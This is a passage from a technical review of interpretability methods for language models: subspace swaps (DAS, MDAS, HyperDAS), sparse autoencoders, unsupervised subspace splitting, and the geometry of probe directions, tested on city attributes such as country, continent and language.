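Sun and colleagues found that the vectors *v* form a cluster for each attribute, except that those for latitude and longitude are very similar. From this they suggest that the method can separate attributes because each lies in a different subspace. But the subspaces can differ very little, because a reflection leaves at least 127 of the 128 dimensions in place. The subspaces for any two attributes therefore share at least 126 dimensions. If HyperDAS separates country from continent, it must do so through the few remaining dimensions or by choosing different tokens. Its high scores are good evidence that country can be changed by itself, but they don't show that country and continent occupy mostly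 different parts of the space.

HyperDAS also shows how a powerful search could pass the test without finding any subspace. The second network could learn to edit only when the question is about the targeted attribute, which would give perfect isolation. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the words that name the attribute in the base prompt. During training, the method can also blend the vectors of many tokens. On occupations, three versions all scored about 94 on Disentangle while blending was allowed. Once each edit had to copy one token to one other token, the two versions with a badly chosen penalty on blending failed.

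### What the non-linear methods imply

If attributes lie in linear subspaces, a rotation should be enough to isolate them. Results from a 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop shared task on the *MIB* tests seemed to suggest otherwise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two entries from one team that extend DAS with non-linear functions. One applies tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The other also adds a small neural network. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tanh version scored 89 for continent, 79 for country and 79 for language at the best layer, and the version with the network scored 89, 78 and 79. Ordinary DAS had scored 83, 64 and 70.

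These gains are large, particularly for country, but they are weak evidence that the attributes are encoded non-linearly. According to Arad and colleagues, the small network operates only during training. If the final swap still uses a rotation, the improvement means that ordinary training had missed a better linear subspace. The swap in the tanh version may also be equivalent to a linear one. If it applies tanh to each rotated coordinate separately, replacing tanh(2) with tanh(5) and undoing the tanh is the same as replacing 2 with 5.

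Adding the extra network also did not improve results on cities over tanh alone. The simplest explanation is that DAS scores underestimate how well a linear subspace can isolate an attribute. Arad and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, that an expressive method could learn the attribute itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

### Success through a dormant direction

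Even a plain rotation can mislead. DAS keeps whatever directions make the swap work, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can work along a direction that the model doesn't use to represent the attribute. Their construction combines two directions at right angles to each other:

- The **disconnected** direction takes different values for the two inputs, but nothing later in the model reads it.
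- The **dormant** direction can change the output, but it has the same value for both inputs.

Swapping the disconnected direction or the dormant one by itself can't change the answer, because the first has no effect on later layers and swapping the second replaces a number with the same number. The problem is that swapping the direction halfway between them can change the answer.

Suppose the first coordinate of a city's vector is the disconnected direction, with the value −1 for European cities and 1 for Asian ones. The second coordinate is the dormant direction and is 0 for every city. If it ever rose above 0.5, later layers would answer "Asia". Paris is then (−1, 0) and Tokyo is (1, 0), and the halfway direction is (0.71, 0.71). Paris has the coefficient −0.71 along it and Tokyo has 0.71, a difference of about 1.41. Swapping this component gives

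(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model answers "Asia". The edit has turned the difference in the disconnected coordinate into a change in the dormant one. A researcher would conclude that the halfway direction carries the continent, although the model never obtained the continent from it before the edit. No unedited city in this example has the vector (0, 1).

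An isolation term wouldn't catch this mistake. A dormant direction that affects only answers about continents wouldn't change answers about the country or the language, so MDAS would give it a high score.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem mainly inside feed-forward layers. The hidden part of such a layer is typically about four times as wide as the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the layer's output. They found such misleading directions in GPT-2 on a task with people's names, and also in factual recall. For facts, they showed that a swap along one direction has nearly the same effect as a small edit to the layer's weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

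They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for the city results. Many components read the stream, so a direction that affects none of them is harder to find. Still, a later token can get information about "Paris" only through attention, and a subspace of several hundred dimensions could include directions that have no effect on the answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next component, so a faithful direction will often have a part along them. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing that part and checking whether the swap still works, which Wu and colleagues say can reject good directions.

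Their example is a tiny network that copies its input. An input *x* produces the hidden vector (*x*, 0, *x*), and the network adds twice the second number to the third to get its output. Makelov and colleagues accept the third direction, (0, 0, 1), as faithful. Replacing input 1's value along this direction with input 5's changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of the direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the same swap along this vector gives only 1.8, so the test classifies the accepted direction as illusory.

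This result depends on the vector's length. The swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the swap gives 5 and the direction passes, but so does (0.71, 0.71, 0), which Makelov and colleagues regard as misleading. Without rescaling, both directions fail. So the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion but not their calculation.

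Their objection to the experimental evidence is stronger. In the names task, swaps inside feed-forward layers produced the desired answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the swap shifted the model's preference between two names, and that preference can shift a good deal without changing the answer. RAVEL counts only changed answers, and by that measure a country swap succeeds on two thirds of unseen cities, which is much harder to dismiss than a 4% success rate.

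Both sides could be right about the city subspaces, because they care about different things. Whether the edit uses a dormant direction matters a great deal for the claim that the model itself stores the continent in that subspace, but not for someone who only wants to edit the continent.

### Why the map has to be restricted

DAS uses a rotation to perform a swap, but any invertible map would fit the definition of a swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if researchers allow every such map.

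They proved that the test then becomes uninformative. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map aligns the two. The proof relies mainly on two of these assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different vectors, so the map can identify the input from its vector, compute any quantity from that input, and place the result in the coordinates to be swapped, even if the network itself never computes that quantity. The second is that some vector produces each possible output, so the inverse map can send every swapped combination to a vector that gives the required answer.

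The experiments also included networks that can't do the task. The language models were from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model must name the recipient. Only the two larger models learn to do this. With a flexible non-linear map, swapping a variable that represents the order of the names had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even in models with random weights.

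The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. The success of rotations followed the model's improvement fairly closely and came near 100% only in the fully trained model, while the most flexible map was near 100% throughout. This suggests that a rotation depends on structure the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition, and the rotations sometimes did better than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

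The rotation test on cities assumes linearity. A successful rotation shows that changing a linear subspace is enough to change the attribute to the measured degree. If a non-linear map worked better, that would not show that the model stores the attribute non-linearly, because such a map can succeed even where the model has stored nothing.

### Controls for the search

Testing on **held-out entities** is a good way to catch a flexible map that has only fitted its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map performed poorly on the new names because it had learned the particular names in the training data. RAVEL's unseen cities provide the same check, and the MDAS subspaces generalised to them to a considerable degree.

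Testing on held-out cities doesn't rule out a dormant direction, though. In the example above, the disconnected coordinate is −1 for every European city, including new ones, so the misleading swap would work just as well on them. Detecting it requires evidence about unedited runs. One could check whether the edited vectors resemble those of real cities, or trace which later components read the subspace. Makelov and colleagues did this tracing for a direction in the names task that they regard as genuine.

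Running the search on a model with random weights measures how high it can score without anything the model learned in training. This control is essential when the prompt contains the answer, as in the names task. It matters less for facts about cities, because random weights don't encode the fact that Tokyo is in Asia. A stricter control for facts is to assign each training city an arbitrary continent and run the search again. If swaps then produce the arbitrary continents on the training cities, the search is flexible enough to memorize them.

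**Matched subspace size** matters because swapping a larger subspace moves more of the vector, even if the subspace is untrained. On average, swapping a random subspace with *k* of *d* dimensions moves the vector a fraction *k*/*d* of the way towards the source. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this fraction is about 3% for the 128 dimensions of HyperDAS, 12.5% for the 512 dimensions in *MIB*, and 50% for the 2,048 dimensions of the largest subspaces in the original RAVEL experiments. A trained subspace should therefore be compared with a random one of the same size, and two models should be compared using subspaces that cover the same share of their dimensions.

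The search can also fail, which is some evidence that its successes are meaningful. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could detect from its activations whether a column of digits had received a carried 1. Dalton then tried to swap carries between problems, using a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap gave the predicted sum in only 1.6% of cases at an early stage of the model's fine-tuning and 12.5% at the final stage, so the trained rotation could not reliably change the carries that probes could detect. Dalton notes that the search might have been run in the wrong place or that the model might not add by carrying.

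*MIB* found a more misleading failure, also with carries. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS was meant to find the carry but probably found the tens digit of the answer. It seemed to succeed when the two sums in each pair differed only in whether there was a carry, but in those pairs the carry always determined the tens digit. With random pairs, which broke this link, the swaps failed completely. City attributes pose the same risk. If every source city with a different language also has a different country, a country subspace could be mistaken for a language subspace until the test includes pairs that differ in only one of the two.

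### Sorting cities by whether the language swap works

Language was the weakest of the three attributes discussed for Llama-2-7B, and Li and colleagues examined it more closely in May 2026. They trained MDAS on the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 14. On held-out data, swapping the resulting subspace had the predicted effect only 14.3% of the time. To find out where the swap worked, they tried it between every pair of cities in both directions. They linked two cities if both swaps gave the predicted answers, then looked for groups in which nearly every pair was linked.

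About 10% of all pairs were linked. Swaps succeeded about 98% of the time within each of two groups, one of mostly English-speaking cities and the other of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Swaps among the remaining cities rarely worked. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated language by "collapsing" it, leaving a subspace that distinguishes a few major languages but lacks the detail needed to change one language into another.

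The 98% is less informative than it looks, because when both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after the swap is "English", which the model would have answered anyway. A subspace with no effect would pass, and would also produce roughly the observed share of linked pairs. If 30% of the cities spoke English, 20% spoke Spanish and the rest were spread over many languages, about 0.3² + 0.2² = 13% of pairs would share a language. The groups may therefore reflect which languages are common in the dataset rather than anything the subspace distinguishes.

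Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on features of the model's activations, and it identified new cities as English-speaking or Spanish-speaking with 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contain this information, but the result doesn't show that the MDAS subspace does. Counting only pairs of cities with different languages would settle whether the subspace contains coarse information about language or almost none.

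In either case, the search achieved isolation largely by failing to change the target attribute, as it had on reworded prompts in Llama-2-7B. *MIB*'s score of 70 for language in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggests that a better subspace exists, and the shared task's score of 79 suggests that an even better one does.

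## Looking for attribute subspaces without labels

DAS and MDAS learn from examples in which someone has already distinguished a city's country from its continent. If a method without attribute labels found the same division, that would be stronger evidence that the division exists in the model. Researchers have looked for such divisions with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features, and with a newer method that splits the whole residual stream into about a dozen subspaces.

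### How to swap a sparse autoencoder's features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the standard form, an encoder computes the feature values *f*, and a decoder turns them back into an approximation of *x*:

*f* = ReLU(W_e(*x* − *b*) + *b*_e)

approximation = W_d *f* + *b*_d

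ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training uses ordinary text without labels and minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values, which keeps most of those values at zero.

Labels come back in when a researcher has to decide which features carry the country. Chaudhary and Geiger learn a mask with one number *m* per feature. If *f* holds the feature values for the base city and *f′* those for the source city, the mixed values are

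new *f* = (1 − σ(*m*/T)) *f* + σ(*m*/T) *f′*

where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. During training they lower T from 10 to 0.1, which pushes each feature towards coming entirely from one city or the other. The search adjusts only the mask, so it can choose among the SAE's features but can't create new ones. The decoder then turns the mixed values into a vector, which replaces the one at the city's name.

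This edit reads with the encoder and writes with the decoder, like the edit that used both the probe vector and the representation vector in the earlier example of a city's age and size. In principle, an SAE can therefore separate attributes whose directions are not at right angles. But the decoded vector only approximates the original, so the model may lose facts about the city even if nothing is swapped.

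### Four SAEs on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs on the country and continent of 40 cities. OpenAI's SAE keeps only the largest feature values, and Joseph Bloom's has the standard form. The two from Apollo are also trained to preserve the model's final output (end-to-end training). Each city's name is a single token, and GPT-2 small correctly gives its country and continent when the prompt includes five worked examples.

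Each cell gives the Disentangle score for the country swap, then for the continent swap:

| What the experimenters swap | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual entries of the vector | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI SAE features | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom SAE features | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Apollo SAE features (better version) | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 |
| DAS subspace | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |

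The OpenAI SAE's score of 73 means almost no separation, because a swap that does nothing scores about 72 on these cities. At layer 1, the SAE's country swap gave the new country 95% of the time but preserved the continent only 51%. Its continent swap preserved the country 97% of the time but gave the new continent only 49%.

The other SAEs score lower partly because their approximations lose facts. With Bloom's SAE at layer 1 and no swap, GPT-2 small gave the right country for only 56% of prompts and the right continent for 47%. For one Apollo SAE, the figures are 1% and 0%. These are hard to reconcile with its 86% success rate at changing the country, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.

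Chaudhary and Geiger conclude from the DAS scores that separate linear subspaces for country and continent exist, and that an SAE whose features spanned them would do equally well. But the comparison gives DAS an advantage. The test pairs are new combinations of the same 40 cities used in training, so the DAS subspaces may fit only those cities, like the early-layer subspaces in Llama-2-7B. The SAE features were already fixed when the cities were chosen, so only the mask could adapt to them.

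The DAS subspaces are also very unequal in size, with country taking up 76% of the dimensions at layer 1 and continent 21%. Since the test covers only these two attributes, swapping the country subspace could also transfer the city's language, time zone and other untested attributes without lowering the score. The result is better evidence that continent can be separated from the city's other attributes than that country has a small subspace of its own.

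### Newer SAEs do better

*SAEBench* applies the RAVEL test to more than 200 SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It uses the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It chooses features with a mask trained on 7,000 examples. The answer should change in half of these examples and stay the same in the other half. The original RAVEL experiments chose features with a linear probe instead, which may partly explain why their SAE scored slightly below a swap that does nothing.

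Recent Disentangle scores for SAEs are around 0.7 out of 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average of 0.706 over five runs of the test on an SAE with about 65,000 features from Google's Gemma Scope collection. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an SAE trained on rescaled activations from the same layer, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an Isolation score of 0.736. *SAEBench* reports 0.87 for an MDAS rotation trained together with a mask.

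If doing nothing scores 0.5, these SAEs achieve a little over half the separation that the supervised rotation does. The true baseline could be higher, because most Nobel laureates are men, so many test pairs may share a gender.

Chanin's repeated runs also suggest that some features carry more than one attribute. Across the five runs, the standard deviation was 0.019 for the Cause score but only 0.001 for the Disentangle score, which is the average of Cause and Isolation. Isolation must therefore have fallen by almost exactly as much as Cause rose. The SAE was the same each time, so the mask search seems to have included some mixed features in one run and left them out in another. Chanin estimates that if two SAEs are each run once, their scores must differ by at least 0.075 on Cause, but only 0.004 on Disentangle, for the difference to be reliable.

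Training an SAE for sparsity can merge a country and its continent into one feature. Suppose a model represents "Asia" and "India" along orthogonal directions, each with length 1. An SAE with a feature for each direction represents Mumbai with two active features, whose values add up to 2. An SAE with a single feature halfway between them uses only that one, with a value of 1.41. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature even though the model represents the two facts separately, and swapping that feature changes the country and the continent together. *SAEBench* calls the general problem feature absorption: when one concept implies another, the feature for the specific concept tends to represent the broader one too, in place of the broader concept's own feature. An SAE's failure to separate country from continent is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't separate them.

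It's not clear how much of the gap is due to absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in nested dictionaries, had the least absorption and the best RAVEL scores in *SAEBench*. But the training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced absorption compared with an ordinary SAE without changing the RAVEL score much. Sparsity may also matter in other ways. *SAEBench* found that RAVEL scores were highest when more than 400 features could be active at once, well above the usual 20 to 200. It suggests that a tighter limit forces several concepts into one feature.

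End-to-end SAEs like Apollo's have also done poorly beyond GPT-2 small. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that they had notably lower RAVEL scores than other SAEs, even though they preserved the model's predictions about as well. An SAE can evidently preserve the model's outputs without having features that match the attributes.

### Splitting the whole residual stream

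An SAE produces single directions, which someone still has to group by attribute. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) look for the groups directly. Their method, neighbor distance minimization, learns one rotation of the residual stream and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, each a subspace orthogonal to the others.

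The method assumes that a model keeps track of variables that each take one value at a time. The previous word can't be both "the" and "under", for example. If a subspace holds exactly one such variable, the activations projected onto it should fall into tight clusters, and each will have a close neighbour. If it mixes parts of two variables, there are more combinations and the neighbours are further away. The search therefore chooses the rotation that minimises

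average over activations of [sum over subspaces of the distance to the nearest other activation within that subspace]

Suppose one variable takes the values 0, 1 and 2 along the first axis, another takes the same values along the second, and each of the nine combinations occurs once. On either axis, every point shares its coordinate with two others, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each of the four corner points is 0.71 from its nearest neighbour on one of the new axes. The average distance per point, summed over both axes, rises from 0 to 0.31, so the search would select the original axes.

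The search determines the number and size of the subspaces as it runs. In GPT-2 small, it starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much the contents of one block reduce uncertainty about the other. It merges pairs whose mutual information is high for their size, and stops when no such pairs are left.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on two tasks for which earlier research had worked out what information GPT-2 small uses at which layer. In one, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a sentence where the first year ended in 01. At layer 9, which they had split into 13 subspaces, changing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid endings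 by 30 percentage points, while changing any other lowered it by no more than about 5.

They summarised five such tests with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when a single subspace has all of it. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE features and 0.21 for a random rotation. They chose the best of 24 settings using these same tests, and the worst setting averaged 0.52, so the advantage over SAE clusters depends partly on that choice.

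The subspaces mostly hold broad kinds of information. At layer 4 of GPT-2 small, separate subspaces hold the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic. In larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict facts stored in the model. In one example, Max Planck wins the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model must then name his prize. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. It gave that answer every time when Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person. That subspace seems to hold stored knowledge about the entity the model is currently processing, while a separate 64-dimensional one matters for copying from the text.

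This division is much coarser than one subspace per attribute. Huang and Hahn took the laureates from RAVEL but chose not to look for separate attributes. They expect that a city's country and continent would not "naturally" fall into separate subspaces, and add that their method might merge the two even if they were separate in the model.

The second point matters more here because a city's country determines its continent, so a merger of the two subspaces would reflect geography and provide little evidence about the model. City names are also rare in ordinary text, so separating their attributes would hardly reduce the average distance. The method could support separation by finding it, but a failure to find it would be only weak evidence against it.

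Huang and Hahn's reasoning suggests when to expect orthogonal attributes. They trained a small network to compress 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions, with at most one feature active per group. The network represented the two groups in orthogonal subspaces. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, so that the two were rarely active together, the subspaces were less strictly orthogonal. A city always has both a language and a latitude, so training puts pressure on a model to keep such attributes from interfering. But the two groups in the toy network were also independent of each other, unlike most attributes of a city.

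### One group for cities, countries and continents

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine the two approaches. Their SAE replaces single features with groups of features, each with its own small subspace. For each token, the encoder computes several numbers per group and keeps only the groups whose numbers are largest overall. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups, so a group can use all of its dimensions and still count only once toward the limit.

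The motivation is that an ordinary SAE breaks up features that need more than one dimension. Suppose a feature can point anywhere in a plane, like the months on a circle, and the SAE can use only one direction at a time. To keep the error below 10%, it needs 16 directions, each covering about 11.5 degrees. A two-dimensional group can represent the whole plane exactly. In GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi could identify the particular month, country, colour or other member of a category with 86% accuracy from six numbers in one group, compared with 69% from up to six features of the best ordinary SAE. However, the SAE with groups approximated the activations slightly less accurately.

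In Mistral-7B, the group that best distinguished geographical names from other words was Group 1570, which responds to cities such as "Chicago", countries such as "France" and continents such as "Europe". Cities and countries occupied distinct regions in a two-dimensional plot of the group's values for RAVEL's 3,552 cities and their associated countries and continents.

The plot compares the word "Paris" with the word "France", so it isn't evidence that country and continent share a subspace. Separation is about two properties of Paris itself, its country and its continent, both of which the model has to represent when it processes "Paris". A group that encoded only whether a name refers to a city, a country or a continent would produce the same plot without encoding the country of any city.

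Even if Group 1570 carried both the country and the continent of Paris, the two attributes could still occupy separate subspaces within it. The groups in Mistral-7B each have eight dimensions, enough for a country subspace and a continent subspace that are orthogonal to each other. Finding the attributes in two different groups would not show that they were orthogonal either, because the training does not require the groups to be orthogonal.

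Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on the groups for months and weekdays. Removing the month group's subspace from the activations at a month's name lowered the probability that Mistral-7B would repeat a month from 86% to 41%, while removing the weekday group's subspace lowered it only to 85%. The model therefore uses these groups, and the two categories are largely separate. The corresponding experiment for a city's attributes would swap parts of Group 1570 between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and check the model's answers about country, continent and language.

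## What a high cosine between two attribute directions shows

Swap tests suit attributes with short, definite values, such as a country. For numeric attributes such as a birth year, researchers more often fit one direction per attribute and report the cosine of the angle between the directions. Simple arithmetic shows that a model can keep two attributes apart even when this cosine is near 1, and can represent them together even when it is near 0.

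### One model, two cosines

Suppose a model represents a city's age along the direction (1, 0) and its size along (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. A city with age 2 and size 1 gets the vector 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 0.6).

A probe vector for age has to respond to age and ignore size. Its product with (1, 0) must therefore be 1, and its product with (0.8, 0.6) must be 0. Only (1, −4/3) meets both conditions. The matching probe vector for size is (0, 5/3). Both read the city exactly:

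age = 1 × 2.8 − 4/3 × 0.6 = 2

size = 0 × 2.8 + 5/3 × 0.6 = 1

The cosine between these two probe vectors is −0.8, whereas the cosine between the representation vectors is 0.8. Two researchers studying the same model could therefore report opposite signs and both be right, if they compared different kinds of vector. Even for age alone, the representation vector and the probe vector have a cosine of only 0.6.

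The overlap makes the readings more sensitive to noise. Each probe vector has length 5/3, so random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate causes an error with a standard deviation of 0.17 in the reading. If the size and age directions were at right angles, the error would have a standard deviation of 0.1. In general, two unit representation vectors with cosine *c* need probe vectors of length at least 1/√(1 − *c*²). This minimum is 1.7 at a cosine of 0.8, 3.2 at 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. Exact linear reading is impossible only at a cosine of 1 or −1, but it may already be useless in practice at 0.99.

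### Adding a shared offset

With more dimensions, the representation vectors can all be close together while the probe vectors are close together too. Garg and colleagues prove this with a short construction. They give each attribute *i* its own direction *c*ᵢ, nearly at right angles to all the others and to two extra directions, *p* and *q*. Then they add a multiple λ of the extra directions:

representation vector of *i* = *c*ᵢ + λ*p*

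probe vector of *i* = *c*ᵢ + λ*q*

Every term in the dot product of one attribute's probe vector and another's representation vector is close to 0, so the probe barely responds to the other attribute. For example, take λ = 3 and two attributes in four dimensions, with exact right angles between the components. The representation vectors are (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0), and the probe vectors are (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 3). The two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9, as do the two probe vectors, yet each probe gives 1 on its own attribute's representation vector and 0 on the other's. The cosine between an attribute's representation vector and its probe vector is only 0.1.

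All the alignment in this example comes from the offset, which doesn't distinguish one attribute from another. In real residual streams, a few coordinates with very large values can have a similar effect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probe directions in a base model with those in a successor distilled from it. For one pair of models, the raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data the probes were fitted to, because those few coordinates dominated the result. The paper compares the directions after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, and does not interpret the raw cosines.

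Garg and colleagues also show that limits on the lengths of the vectors rule out such extreme arrangements. The reason is easiest to see when the probes are exact. Let *L* be the length of an attribute's representation vector times the length of its probe vector. Since the product of the two vectors is 1, their cosine is 1/*L*. Any other attribute that this probe ignores must have its representation vector at a right angle to the probe vector. It can then line up only with the part of the first representation vector that is also at a right angle to the probe vector, which gives

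cosine between the two representation vectors ≤ √(1 − 1/*L*²)

When *L* = 1, the limit is 0, so the two attributes must be orthogonal. In the age and size example, *L* is 5/3 and the limit is 0.8, which equals the cosine between the two directions. In the construction with the offset, *L* is 10 and the limit is 0.995. A researcher with good estimates of both vectors for one attribute can therefore calculate how close any cleanly separated attribute could lie to it.

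### Correlated attributes tilt the directions

The discussion so far assumed that the representation vectors were known, but a researcher has to estimate them from examples. Many common methods start from covariance, which measures how much each coordinate of the activations rises with the attribute. For a numeric attribute, partial least squares (PLS) first finds the covariance direction. For an attribute with two values, the difference between the average activations for each value also points in the covariance direction.

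Take two attributes *y*₁ and *y*₂, each with variance 1, and let their correlation across the sampled entities be ρ. Suppose the model writes them along *a*₁ and *a*₂, which have length 1 and are at right angles:

*h* = *y*₁*a*₁ + *y*₂*a*₂

The covariance of *h* with *y*₁ is *a*₁ + ρ*a*₂, because *y*₂ rises by ρ on average when *y*₁ rises by 1. In the same way, the covariance of *h* with *y*₂ is ρ*a*₁ + *a*₂. The product of these two vectors is 2ρ and each has a squared length of 1 + ρ², so

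cosine = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.8, even though the model writes the two attributes at right angles.

An ordinary regression probe corrects for the covariance among the activations, so it can do better. Without noise, it recovers *a*₁ and *a*₂ exactly in this example. With noise, it pays to use the correlated attribute as a second clue, and the probe vectors tilt towards each other. The last column assumes noise with variance 1 along both axes, as large as the variance of each attribute:

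| Correlation ρ | Cosine of covariance directions | Cosine of regression probes, no noise | Cosine of regression probes, with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.96 |

Ridge regression penalises large weights and is common when activations have thousands of dimensions. It tilts the probes in the same way as noise does.

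Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) describe the same problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender. They avoid this by using pairs of words that differ only in the concept of interest, such as "king" and "queen". Such pairs don't exist for most attributes of real entities. For example, no other city differs from Paris only in its longitude.

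If both attributes are labelled, subtracting ρ times the second covariance direction from the first removes the correlated attribute's contribution. This leaves (1 − ρ²)*a*₁, which points along *a*₁. With ρ = 0.5, (1, 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.5, 1) = (0.75, 0). Regressing the activations on both attributes together makes the same correction automatically. Neither method can correct for unlabelled attributes, and a place's latitude is correlated with its climate, its wealth and much else.

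Correlation between the attributes can also make overlapping directions look orthogonal. If the model wrote the attributes along (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the representation vectors would have a cosine of −0.8. But with ρ = 0.5, the covariance directions would be (0.6, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.6), which are orthogonal.

### Which inner product?

The cosine depends on the ordinary dot product, which gives every coordinate the same weight and may not be the right way to measure angles inside a model. A second model could store the city above as (2, 1) instead of (2.8, 0.6), with age along (1, 0) and size along (0, 1). If the weights that read these vectors changed to match, the two models could give the same answers, but the cosine between age and size would be 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second.

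Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under fairly mild conditions, if two models give the same output scores for every input, an invertible linear map plus a shift turns one model's final-layer vectors into the other's. Every linear probe on one model then has a counterpart on the other that gives the same readings, but the angles between attribute directions can differ between the two models.

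Park and colleagues conclude that training does not determine an inner product for a model's output vectors, and they propose choosing one based on what concepts mean. A model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's output vector and the final vector for the text. The direction for male⇒female is the average difference between the output vectors of pairs such as "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Gender and English⇒French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call an inner product causal if it makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

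To find one, they assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *v*

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The derivation leaves one scale factor free for each dimension, and Park and colleagues simply set them all to 1.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, including country⇒capital, and found that most pairs were nearly orthogonal. Surprisingly, this was also largely true under the ordinary dot product. The main exceptions included frequent⇒infrequent, which had high ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts and much lower ones under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the meanings of the concepts,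 but the causal one still did. So a cosine may not mean the same thing in two models.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this kind of orthogonality is almost automatic. Multiplying by the inverse covariance amounts to "whitening", a change of coordinates that makes the output vectors vary equally in all directions and spreads them as far apart as it can. They ran the code from a follow-up paper on concept hierarchies and got the same right angles for categories of random, unrelated objects and for random, untrained output vectors. Words for joy also came out roughly orthogonal to sadness, though one might expect them to point away from it.

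The non-orthogonal concepts in Llama-2-7B are also less informative than they look. Under the causal inner product, English⇒French overlaps strongly with French⇒Spanish and French⇒German, but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish. Subtraction alone would produce this pattern. If English, French and Spanish had orthogonal directions of equal length, French minus English and Spanish minus French would still have a cosine of −0.5, because both contain French. The same is true of a city's attributes. The directions from France to Japan and from France to Spain have a cosine of 0.5 even if every country has its own orthogonal direction.

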